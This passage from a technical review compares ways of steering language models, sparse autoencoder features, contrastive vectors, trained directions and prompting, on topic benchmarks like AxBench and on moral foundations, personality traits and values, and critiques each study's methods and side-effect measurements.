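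Each concept has 144 training texts, half positive and half negative. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers. The negative texts are the Gemma model's answers to a separate set of instructions, which all the concepts share. This contrast is crude compared with the one behind a good value vector, because the positive and negative texts also differ in author, subject and often genre.

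Six of the twelve methods matter most here:

- **Difference of means** adds a contrastive vector built from the 144 texts.
- **SAE** adds the decoder direction of the feature that the label came from.
- **SAE-A** adds the direction of whichever feature best separates the positive training texts from the negative ones.
- **ReFT-r1** adds a direction that it learns by training on the same texts.
- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of extra weights on the positive texts.
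- **Prompting** has GPT-4o mini turn the label into an instruction, which goes in front of the user's request.

The steered model then answers ten general requests that have nothing to do with the concept. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five of the requests, and scored it on the other five. GPT-4o mini graded each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

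overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

It is zero if any of the three grades is zero.

In one published example, the instruction is to explain natural selection and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model compared nature to a master artist and then explained how birds' beaks evolve. It received 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and its score is the harmonic mean of these grades, 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. The model steered with a feature began, "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and then praised the participants for their enthusiasm. Its grades were 1, 1 and 2, so its score is 3/(1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2.

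An answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since the lowest nonzero score is 1, an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the answers scored above zero.

### What the benchmark found

The table gives the steering scores, both averaged over the four settings and for the larger model alone, along with scores for detecting the concept in text. A detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

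| Method | Steering, average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |

Difference of means scored only 0.074 higher than the labelled features, while prompting scored 0.655 higher than difference of means, a gap almost nine times as large. Difference of means won 58.7% of its concept-by-concept comparisons with features, counting ties as half a win, but only 52.2% in layer 31 of the larger model. Prompting won 94.5% of its comparisons with features, which makes it the better choice for simply getting a model to mention a topic.

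ReFT-r1 is the most informative row for choosing a direction. Like the three methods below it, it steers by adding a multiple of one direction at one layer, but it finds the direction differently. During training, it measures how far each token's activation points along a candidate vector w, averages the k largest values, and adds w times that average to every token's activation. It then adjusts w to make the steered model more likely to give the positive answers, while penalizing activation along w outside the k strongest tokens. From the same 144 texts, this produced a direction that scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. A single direction can therefore do much better than the features or the contrastive vectors did, and much of the reason for their low scores is the choice of direction. But training doesn't guarantee a good direction. Another method, which learned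 a vector from the positive answers without measuring activations along it or fixing its length, scored 0.026.

A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so the detection scores are less impressive than they look. Using the training texts to choose a sparse autoencoder feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse, which is an awkward result for features.

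All the feature scores in the table come from adding decoder directions. Clamping the same features scored about half as high and won 41.6% of its comparisons with adding. These clamping results are the least reliable part of the benchmark because of the doubts about how Wu and colleagues implemented clamping, but the comparison of directions doesn't depend on them.

### Objections to the result

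Because the concepts are feature labels, a wrong label lowers the feature's score but not the contrastive vector's. If a feature labelled "rental services" actually makes the model write about cars, adding it to the residual stream will score close to zero, however well it steers towards cars. The contrastive vector avoids this problem because it comes from texts about rental services. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. The detection score of 0.695 supports this, since many features were not reliably active on texts written to match their labels.

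Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because SAE-A picks features without using their labels and steers no better. But it still picks features by what activates them, which can differ from what they make the model write. Arad and colleagues address this by filtering features by output score. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks steering methods on AxBench, their filtered features average 0.508 in the larger model, compared with 0.240 for difference of means in the same two layers. However, difference of means was scored on all 500 concepts, while the filtered average seems to leave out concepts whose features were discarded.

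Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report in the AxBench paper that they chose the strength separately for every concept. A fairer criticism is that they tested each strength on only five answers, so chance could greatly affect which one they chose.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, used one steering strength per method. They reused AxBench's set of 500 concepts but built cleaner contrastive pairs, in which the same instruction gets one answer with the concept and one without. On 50 concepts in layer 20 of the larger model, difference of means raised the overall score by 0.35, ReFT-r1 by 0.58 and prompting by 1.03. The two feature methods raised it by 0.08 and 0.07. The wider gap between vectors and features could come from using the same strength for every concept, which works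 poorly for some features, or from the cleaner pairs, which help only the vectors and SAE-A.

Features differ in how strongly they must be steered. In the refusal test in *Look Before You Steer*, the share of features that never responded was 46% in layer 36 of this model and 2.7% in layer 20. But choosing the best strength for each concept doesn't make every feature work. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tried seven strengths on features for ten concepts and kept the best for each, and only one concept, "JSON references", scored above zero.

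The judge also makes mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with a feature for Spain and asked for a block of code, it wrote the code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for including Spain. With a cavalry feature, a sentence about a chicken that is ready to eat became one about a horse, and the judge again detected no sign of the concept. An example from Wu and colleagues looks just as odd. A model steered strongly towards enjoyable experiences wrote about laughter and picnics and never mentioned natural selection, yet the printed grades are 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance.

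Such errors add noise to every method's score, and a single wrong zero reduces an otherwise good answer's score to zero. They could explain the methods' ranking only if they lowered scores for features more than for vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen tested for bias between methods in a small trial with Danish students. The students graded some things more generously than GPT-4o mini did, but the trial gave no clear evidence of such a bias.

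### Jørgensen and Hansen's reply

In their 2026 reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags people gave their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, covering subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as predicting the tag if that share passed a threshold. They scored these predictions against the real tags using the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of tagged posts they catch. They used a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common a tag is.

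The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. They clamped each feature at 20 levels, from 100 to 575, while the larger Gemma 2 model answered 20 of AxBench's general requests. They used some of the answers to choose the best level for each pair and the others to score it, and repeated this with different splits.

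On several forums, the clamped features scored about 0.6, close to LoRA's score in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, though the features nearly matched it on the concept grade alone. The researchers tuned their procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and it also worked in layer 17, which they had not used for tuning. It did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

Some of the answers counted as successes are strange. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with an alcohol feature clamped replied "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. When asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, the model with a dinosaur feature clamped listed dinosaur-themed names. That also scored 1.5, because the judge gave full marks for following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think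 it is better suited to research than to products.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that features can perform better than they did on AxBench, but not that they beat contrastive vectors or that a researcher can expect to find a good feature for a chosen concept. AxBench fixes the concepts first and then tests how well each method produces them. Jørgensen and Hansen started with a dictionary of 131,000 features and kept those that matched some tag unusually well, at most 550 feature-tag pairs in each layer. They dropped any tag that no feature matched, which someone who needs a feature for that tag can't do.

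The new concepts also seem to be easier. Prompting scored clearly higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. LoRA and difference of means might have improved too, but neither was run on the new concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen based their claim to match LoRA on a comparison between their features' scores on these seemingly easier concepts and the scores that Wu and colleagues had published for the old ones.

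A fairer test would give features and vectors the same concepts and labelled texts, and *MAxBench* (2026) comes closer to that. It uses public autoencoders and scores every feature by how well its activation separates positive from negative examples. On an AxBench-style scale, combinations of the top features scored 0.67, difference of means 0.56 and prompting 1.77. The first two scores each have a margin of almost 0.3 either way. The features may have had a slight advantage, because their score is for the best of several ways of combining them. When both methods can use labelled examples, neither features nor difference of means seems clearly better on topics.

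The directions that now score highest on AxBench are trained, as ReFT-r1's is. Wu, Yu and colleagues, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train a direction to bring out a concept when added and remove it when subtracted, and it averages 0.720. HyperSteer, a network that generates a vector from a written description of the concept, averages 0.917 over the two settings in which its developers tested it. Prompting averages 0.903 in the same settings, so steering towards a topic can now match prompting on this score. But when Yang and colleagues also measured side effects on knowledge, reasoning and safety, they found that no steering method brought out the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage.

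### Output formats and arithmetic

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the two kinds of direction on tasks that a program can grade, which avoids the problems with an AI judge. In some tasks, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model had to answer in a particular format, such as JSON (a standard data format) or all capitals. In the others, the base versions of Gemma 2 had to solve arithmetic word problems.

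Xie computed the contrastive vector by running the same prompts with and without added text, which was either the format instruction or eight worked solutions, and subtracting the activations without it from those with it. To choose features, Xie listed the most active ones at the end of each kind of prompt, discarded any that appeared on both lists, and steered with the rest one at a time. In both methods, Xie added a multiple of the direction and did not clamp. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the model got a short piece of text instead of steering.

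| Task | No steering | Contrastive vector | Best feature | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | – | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 (the word "JSON") |
| All lower case | 0 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 (an instruction) |
| All capitals | 0 | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 (an instruction) |
| GSM8K, 2B model | 5.8 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 ("Since") |
| GSM8K, 9B model | 22.4 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 ("First") |
| SVAMP, 9B model | 64.7 | 56.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 ("to") |

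Neither method was consistently better. The vector did far better on JSON, and the feature did better on capitals. On GSM8K, the better method depended on the size of the model. On SVAMP, a set of simpler math problems, the vector made the larger model worse than no steering. Xie ran each experiment once, with about 80 to 90 test prompts for each format, so the difference on lower case is about three answers. Xie scored arithmetic generously, counting an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

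The arithmetic results may have little to do with reasoning. Steering at a constant strength made the model repeat "Since Since Since", so Xie let the edit fade to almost nothing over the first eight or nine tokens. The faded edit mostly changed the opening word. The vector made the larger model begin with "First", and typing "First" into the prompt worked almost as well. Similarly, typing "Since" worked about as well as the smaller model's best feature. With eight worked examples in the prompt and no steering, the two models reached 27.3% and 69.7% on GSM8K, well above any result with steering.

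The features' labels were again a poor guide to their effects. One feature that gave 91.1% correct lower-case answers has a Neuronpedia label about audio production, and the best feature for capitals has one about rules in user agreements. For JSON, all three candidate features looked relevant to structured data or code, but their success rates were 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%. In a test of making the model include a particular word, Xie found no usable feature, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction.

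### What carries over to values

A high score for a topic is weak evidence about a value, because AxBench's concept grade rewards mentioning the concept. Of the two answers about leaving a cousin's garage, the first praises loyalty but recommends the cheaper garage, and it could score a full 2. The second favours loyalty without naming it, so it would score at most 1.5 if the judge saw loyalty in it only faintly, and 0 if the judge missed it. A method could therefore rank first on the benchmark with "loyalty" as the target without changing the model's advice.

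Unlike a test of values, AxBench also requires methods to force a concept into answers where it doesn't belong. This may take a stronger and more damaging edit than changing a decision where the value is already relevant, so features and vectors might both do less harm when steering, for example, advice about a cousin. AxBench mostly contrasts a concept with its absence, whereas a good value vector contrasts the value with its opposite in the same situation. This may partly explain the low AxBench score for difference of means. The benchmark's main steering scores also don't test whether a method can weaken a concept, where clamping a feature only when it is active should have the greatest advantage.

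Some of these lessons apply beyond topics. A feature that detects a concept well may steer towards it badly, and there is no reason to expect features for values to differ. The choice of direction can matter more than whether it came from an autoencoder or from a subtraction. Steering can also work less well outside the setting where researchers tuned it. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller Gemma model requests in four languages other than English, difference of means brought out the concept as strongly as in English, but the model's answers strayed much further from the request. Difference of means kept only 46% of its overall gain, while prompting kept all of its gain.

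A study of values should include a prompt as a baseline, but the topic benchmarks don't reliably predict how much it will outperform steering. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test of personalised advice, a prompt naming the person's values did only slightly better than steering.

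## Direct comparisons on moral values and personality

Few researchers have steered the same model towards the same value with both features and a contrastive vector. Yu and colleagues made the largest such comparison, on moral foundations, and features had the stronger effect. But the test conditions were not equal for the two methods in that comparison or in the main one on personality traits.

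### Steering towards five moral foundations

Yu and colleagues started with a published set of one-sentence moral scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They used a language model to write more in the same style, which gave them about 200 scenarios for each moral foundation and about 200 that only breach convention. For each foundation, they built a difference-of-means vector, using the breaches of convention as the negative examples. They did this in seven base models and seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

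For each MFQ-2 item, they added the vector to the last token of the prompt at one layer and computed the expected rating. They used relative strengths (fractions of the usual activation norm) of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in both directions, and fitted a straight line to the changes in the target foundation's score. They repeated this at every layer and, among the layers where the line explained at least 90% of the variation, kept the one with the steepest upward slope.

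At least one layer passed this test in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any smooth response looks like a straight line over a short enough range, and even a random direction will raise a score at some layers and lower it at others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers, so a random direction might often pass at one of them too. Unlike Raj, Yu and colleagues did not steer with random directions, so we don't know how often this would happen.

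A linear effect can still be small. The slope for Mistral 7B was 0.13 in the base model and 2.62 in the chat model. At a strength of 0.20, the largest in the main experiment, these slopes give rises of 0.03 and 0.52 points on a five-point scale. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the slope of 1.42 gives a rise of 0.28 points. The effect also varied by moral foundation. In the same Llama model, an edit of a given length moved the authority score only about a sixth as far as the care score.

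### Ten features against one vector

Yu and colleagues had sparse autoencoders for only four of the 14 models. For each foundation, they took the ten features whose decoder directions were most similar to the contrastive vector. They scaled each direction to length 1, added the ten directions and scaled the sum to length 1. They then added a multiple of this combined direction to the residual stream, as they had done with the contrastive vector, instead of clamping the features.

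The combined features had a steeper effect than the contrastive vector in 17 of 20 cases. A regression of the features' slopes on the vectors' slopes gave a coefficient of 2.57. A few cases with very steep slopes can largely determine this coefficient, so it does not mean that the features were 2.57 times as effective on average.

Nor is this a contest between two independent methods. Suppose the ten decoder directions are at right angles to one another, and each has a cosine similarity of s with the contrastive vector. Their combined direction then has a similarity of

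10s/√10 = √10 × s ≈ 3.2s

With s = 0.2, that comes to 0.63. The feature edit may therefore be a rough copy of the contrastive vector, and it needs the same labelled scenarios. The copy could steer better than the original if the features leave out something unhelpful, such as the style of the scenarios. There are also explanations for better steering that are less favorable to the feature edit.

One is the way Yu and colleagues measured the slopes. They report the change in score per unit of relative strength, k_ρ, which equals the change per unit of length, k_α, times the layer's average norm r:

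k_ρ = k_α × r

If two edits each raise the score by 0.05 points per unit of length, k_ρ is 0.5 for the edit at a layer with a norm of 10 and 2 for the edit at a layer with a norm of 40. Norms grow with depth in these models, so k_ρ favours later layers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore chose each method's layer using k_α, but they reported the effects as k_ρ.

In the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, this procedure put the vector at layer 3 and the features at layer 16. On the measure that decided the comparison, the vector might have had a steeper slope at a later layer. But the vector could be placed at any layer, while the autoencoders covered only every fourth.

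### What the steeper slopes cost

In the two Llama models, the vector was at layer 14 and the features were at layer 16. These layers are too close for their norms to explain much, but the features reduced the model's general ability more than the vector did. The table shows the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, when each edit pushed the model away from a foundation at a relative strength of 0.20.

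| Model | Layer for vector | Layer for features | MMLU change with vector | MMLU change with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 14 | 16 | −0.60 | −3.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 14 | 16 | −0.15 | −1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 3 | 16 | +0.20 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3 30B, base | not tested | 24 | not tested | −0.32 |

When the edits pushed the chat Llama towards a foundation instead, its score fell by 0.30 points with the vector and 3.45 with the features. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, because the unsteered chat Llama scored 62.9% in one and 65.2% in the other, supposedly on the same 2,000 questions. The changes are still informative because each is measured from the unsteered score in its own set, but a gap of a few tenths of a point between them would mean nothing.

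None of the four models allows a clean comparison of the two methods. In the Llama models, the methods were applied at nearly the same layers, but their side effects differed. In Qwen2.5, both methods had negligible side effects but were applied at layers far apart. In Qwen3, nobody measured the contrastive vector's side effects.

The chat Llama results at least allow a rough estimate of how the methods would compare if both lost the same number of points. Pushing towards a foundation, the vector lost only 0.70 points at a strength of 0.40, while the features had already lost 1.56 at 0.10. For the features to shift the questionnaire score further than the vector at the same loss, they would therefore have to move it more than four times as much per unit of strength. Pushing away from a foundation, the vector lost 2.85 points at 0.40 and the features 3.40 at 0.20, so moving the score a little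 over twice as much per unit would be enough. This assumes that the scores keep changing linearly up to 0.40, which Yu and colleagues did not test. It seems quite possible that, at the same loss, the features would still lower a value in this model more than the vector would, but raise one less.

The steeper slopes may also reflect agreement bias, because Yu and colleagues did not correct the MFQ-2 scores for it. Features that made the model agree more would look more effective on all five foundations. Yu and colleagues report only the target foundation's score for each edit, and the other four scores would show whether this happened.

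### Loyalty without a loyalty feature

The features had one notable success in the chat Llama, where they moved the scores for authority and loyalty while the contrastive vectors barely did. Yu and colleagues suggest that chat training had partly merged these two foundations with the direction for social norms. This fits how they built the vectors, which involved subtracting breaches of convention. Respect for authority has a lot in common with respect for convention, so the subtraction probably removes part of what the authority vector should contain.

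But Yu and colleagues chose the features for their similarity to the same weakened vectors, so it is not obvious how those features would recover what the subtraction had removed. The steeper slopes are at least as plausibly due to the larger disturbance the features caused in this model.

The features' labels don't help much here. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe each feature based on the web text that activated it most, and people with expertise in moral foundations checked the descriptions. Care and authority features were the easiest to identify. In the Llama chat model, the care features included ones for mass atrocities and for health and safety advice. The authority features included one for government rules on food safety, but also one for the word "assistant" in job titles.

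GPT-5.1 could not confidently identify any feature for loyalty, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the sample size of 50,000 documents. Ten features still shifted the loyalty score, though none had a label that would have led anyone to choose it for that purpose.

### Transfer to other values and to politics

For the tests on Schwartz's values and politics, Yu and colleagues made a new vector by subtracting the activations on authority scenarios from those on care scenarios. Psychologists find that people who put care first tend to score higher on universalism and benevolence and lower on tradition and conformity, all four of which are among Schwartz's ten values. They also tend to be more liberal.

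The vector moved the PVQ-21 scores in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76%), where chance would give about half. The 84 cases come from six scores in each of 14 models, and the six scores are not independent. The self-transcendence score is the average of universalism and benevolence, and subtracting each model's mean rating makes all the scores depend on one another. A few models could therefore account for many of the successes or failures.

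The count also ignores the size of each shift. The conformity score fell by about 0.24 points in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B at a strength of 0.20, while the benevolence score rose by only 0.0002 points in the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, yet both count as successes.

The political question asked for a position from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The model moved in the intended liberal direction in only four of 14 cases, in the conservative direction in six, and not at all in four. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that chat training discourages models from describing their own politics. Chat training could well explain the four cases with no movement, since all four are chat models. But four of the six that moved in the conservative direction are base models, which had no chat training, so the vector's effect on politics seems unpredictable rather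 than merely suppressed.

The transfer test used only the contrastive vector, so it is unknown whether a feature edit would carry over to other questionnaires better or worse than the vector.

### Personality traits

Personality traits differ from values, but researchers measure and steer both in much the same way. The usual framework is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) compared sparse autoencoder features with contrastive vectors on all five traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model.

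Zhang and colleagues looked for features using 500 pairs of sentences per trait. The sentences in each pair described the same situation and differed only in the reaction. For example, when a friend goes through a break-up, the agreeable speaker offers warmth and the other sticks to practical matters. The researchers kept features that were active in many more sentences from one side of the pairs than from the other. They then steered with each candidate at several strengths and had a language model judge whether the answers changed as expected.

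This second step mattered because one feature was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the others, yet turning it up or down left the model's answers almost unchanged. The automatic judge also accepted too many candidates. In a trial with 723 candidates, it accepted 286, while a panel of psychologists accepted 138, including 103 that the judge had also accepted. Psychologists therefore reviewed the judge's decisions in the final procedure.

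For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used one feature per trait and added or subtracted five times its highest observed activation along the decoder direction. They compared this with a prompting method and with a contrastive vector at the same layer, multiplied by 2 or −2. The table shows how often the model picked an option high in the trait, as a share of its valid answers on TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test. Each pair of numbers gives the result of pushing the trait up and then down.

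| Trait | No steering | Contrastive vector | One feature | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.61 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.14 | 0.66 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.21 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.93 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.10 | 0.22 / 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.40 |

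Clamping the features always moved the trait in the intended direction, and at least 94% of the model's answers were valid. The contrastive vector was much less reliable. It lowered conscientiousness and extraversion whether it was added or subtracted. On neuroticism, the model gave valid answers to only 14% of questions with the vector added and 28% with it subtracted. One invalid answer repeated "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation" more than twenty times. The score of 0.93 is based only on the few valid answers.

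Zhang and colleagues conclude that features are more stable, but their comparison favoured the features. They chose the features' strength of 5 after testing several values, but took the vector's multiplier of 2 from earlier work on other models and behaviours. A vector that makes a model repeat itself at a multiplier of 2 might work well at 0.5. AxBench, despite its own problems, tuned the strength for every method and concept.

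The vector also had to use the same layer as the chosen feature. These layers ranged from 6 to 13 of 32. For openness and conscientiousness they were 6 and 7, well before the middle layers where contrastive vectors usually work best.

The vector moved the model further than the feature did on agreeableness and openness, the two traits where the vector worked in both directions. The gap between the upward and downward scores for agreeableness was 0.39 with the vector and 0.16 with the feature. For openness, the gap was 0.26 with the vector and 0.03 with the feature, so the openness feature had almost no effect. Nearly all the answers were valid in these cases. The prompt also clearly beat the feature on openness and extraversion, but it barely raised neuroticism.

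Almost all of the conscientiousness feature's strongest activations were on the full stops at the end of conscientious sentences. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature summarises the whole sentence, which is possible. But someone who looked only at the tokens that activate it would probably label it a full-stop feature.

### Personality without a contrastive baseline

In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) steered the same DeepSeek model with groups of features. They averaged the layer 19 activations separately for prompts high and low in a trait, ran both averages through the encoder, and ranked features by the difference. For each trait, they turned some features up and others down. They used a grid search to choose how many features to edit and by how much, scoring settings higher for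 similarity to sample texts that expressed the trait and lower for lost MMLU accuracy.

Language models and people then compared journal entries written with and without steering, and judged which showed more of the trait. Each trial had 20 comparisons and counted as correct if the judge picked the steered text in more than 80% of them.

| Trait | Correct trials, language models | Correct trials, people |
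|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

These results are useful because they come from free text, where Frising and Balcells' directions for the same traits had only a weak effect. Openness was again the hardest trait to move. On the similarity measure, pushing openness down made the text more like the high-openness samples than pushing it up did.

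Courtis and Hu calculated a contrastive vector, the difference between the two average activations, but did not steer with it, so their study doesn't show whether features were a good choice. Testing the vector would have taken little extra work. They used MMLU to tune the edits but did not report the scores, though they note that the text became incoherent when the edits were too strong.

### How well vectors fit Schwartz's circle

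Another comparison looks at the directions themselves. If a method captures what values mean, its directions for neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle should be similar, and its directions for opposing values should point apart. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this with a version of the circle that has 20 values. For two values d steps apart, they took the expected similarity to be

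cos(18° × d)

which is about 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites. They subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each one, calculated the actual similarities between all the pairs, and compared the two sets.

Abootorabi and colleagues included a contrastive vector and a vector made from many sparse autoencoder features. In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, the rank correlation with the circle was 0.51 for the feature-based vectors and 0.46 for the contrastive ones. In the chat version, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.24, respectively. The feature-based vectors had a slightly higher correlation both times, but the paper reports no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. Its very small p-values are for each method's correlation with the circle, and they were calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, even though all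 of them come from the same 20 directions.

When steering towards one value, the methods that matched the circle better also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, so the fit seems to predict how steering affects other values. A better fit does not mean a larger shift in the target value, however. Some methods in the same study learn their vectors by training on the desired outputs, and they steered about as well even though their directions showed almost no trace of the circle.

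### Political attitudes, social preferences and risk

No published study seems to have compared sparse autoencoder features with contrastive vectors for steering a model's political attitudes, social preferences (how it weighs its own payoff against other people's) or attitude to risk, though some work comes close.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) located a partisan direction in a language model's activations on tweets and used a sparse autoencoder to break it down into features. Of the ten features that best separated the parties, five represented recognisable political talking points and were active almost only on one party's tweets. The others were harder to interpret, and at least one seems to have ranked highly only because its activation varied a lot. The clear features represent topics, so clamping one would probably produce more of that talking point but not necessarily a more partisan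 model.

The nearest study on risk is *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), which trained classifiers on feature activations and turned them into steering vectors for five traits, including deference and the handling of risk. Half of the risk vector's squared length came from 83 features and 90% from 403, so clamping one feature could reproduce only a small part of it. The vectors for different traits were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086, but their effects on behaviour overlapped, mostly making the model act more or less independently. A direction that looks specific to risk in the residual stream may therefore also change other behaviour.

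The closest evidence on social preferences is a small pilot by Zhang and colleagues on individualism and collectivism. They wrote 320 contrasting pairs from a standard questionnaire and found features that shifted the model's stance. When asked whether independence or interdependence matters more, the unsteered model leaned towards interdependence. Turning one feature up made it call self-reliance "of paramount importance". Both answers discuss the same question, so the feature changed the model's stance and not just the topic. But the pilot gives only a few sample answers, reports no scores and doesn't test a contrastive vector. Kang and colleagues used features to steer a wider range of values, but they compared feature steering with written instructions rather than contrastive vectors.

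### The comparisons side by side

The table includes studies without a contrastive baseline if they steered towards a value or trait discussed above. Every feature-based method in the table adds decoder directions or a vector built from features, so none of these results tests clamping.

| Study | Model | Target | How features were chosen | Baseline | Measure | Which did better | Cost in ability |
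|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Four Llama and Qwen models | Five moral foundations | Ten most similar to the contrastive vector | Contrastive vector | MFQ-2 ratings | Features in 17 of 20 cases, at unmatched layers and costs | At −0.20, up to 3.4 MMLU points for features and 0.6 for the vector |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Big Five | Activity on contrasting pairs, then effect on answers | Contrastive vector and prompt | TRAIT choices | Vector on agreeableness and openness; feature on the other three | Valid answers: 94–99% for features, 14–99% for the vector |
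| Zhang and colleagues, pilot | Same | Individualism and collectivism | Same, with a one-question check | None | Sample answers | No comparison | Not reported |
| Courtis and Hu | Same | Big Five | Difference between encoded averages, then grid search | No contrastive steering | Judges pick the text with more of the trait | No comparison | MMLU used in tuning, scores not reported |
| Abootorabi and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B | 20 Schwartz values | Vector built from many features | Contrastive vector | Match with Schwartz's circle | Features, by a small margin | Not part of this measure |

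## Side effects on other values

Most of the studies so far measured whether an edit moved its target, and sometimes how much it reduced general ability. Someone who steers a model towards loyalty also needs to know how this affects its fairness or its respect for authority. Clamping features ought to have fewer side effects than adding contrastive vectors, because changing one labelled feature should leave the others unchanged.

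### Comparing edits at the same target effect

An edit is specific if it changes the target value much more than it changes other values. As a ratio:

specificity = |change in target| / average |change in other values|

Because of the absolute value bars, a fall counts as much as a rise. Without them, an edit that raised fairness by 0.3 points and lowered authority by 0.3 would seem to have no side effects.

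A weak edit can look specific because its side effects are too small to detect. Suppose a questionnaire can't reliably detect shifts below 0.1 points. An edit that raises loyalty by 0.4 points and four other values by 0.08 each will seem to have moved only loyalty. If doubling the edit's strength doubles every effect, it will raise loyalty by 0.8 and the others by 0.16, and it will seem to have moved all five values, even though its effect on loyalty is still five times its effect on each of the others.

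The ratio can still favour the weaker of two edits, because a strong edit that starts to damage the model will disturb every score. A fair comparison therefore sets both edits to move the target by the same amount, and then looks at what else they move. (Some researchers also try to forecast these side effects before making an edit, as in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026).)

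The choice of other values to test also matters. Conformity and security are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so an edit that raises both may only reflect a link that also exists in people. An edit that raises both conformity and hedonism is harder to explain this way.

Side effects seem to be harmful more often than not. *SteeringSafety* (2025) is a benchmark of how steering one aspect of a model's safety affects others. Of the 990 effects it measured across three models and five methods, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful effects also tended to be larger, accounting for 84.3% of the sum of squared changes.

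### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. Its researchers ran every test on each of 29 features chosen from the 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary. The 29 included features for age stereotypes, working mothers, racism, disability, left-wing politics, political neutrality, refusals and Asian food. The researchers steered by adding a constant multiple of the feature's direction throughout the conversation, including the user's question.

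The researchers tried nine steering factors between −20 and 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, changed little between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, so they studied bias and political opinions only within it. This limits the loss of ability, but it means the features are compared at equal steering strength rather than at equal effect on their targets.

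The table shows how the share of answers opposing abortion or immigration changed as the factor rose from −5 to 5. Anthropic gives the changes as percentages, but they seem to be percentage points, since it calls a drop from 25% to near zero a 25% decrease.

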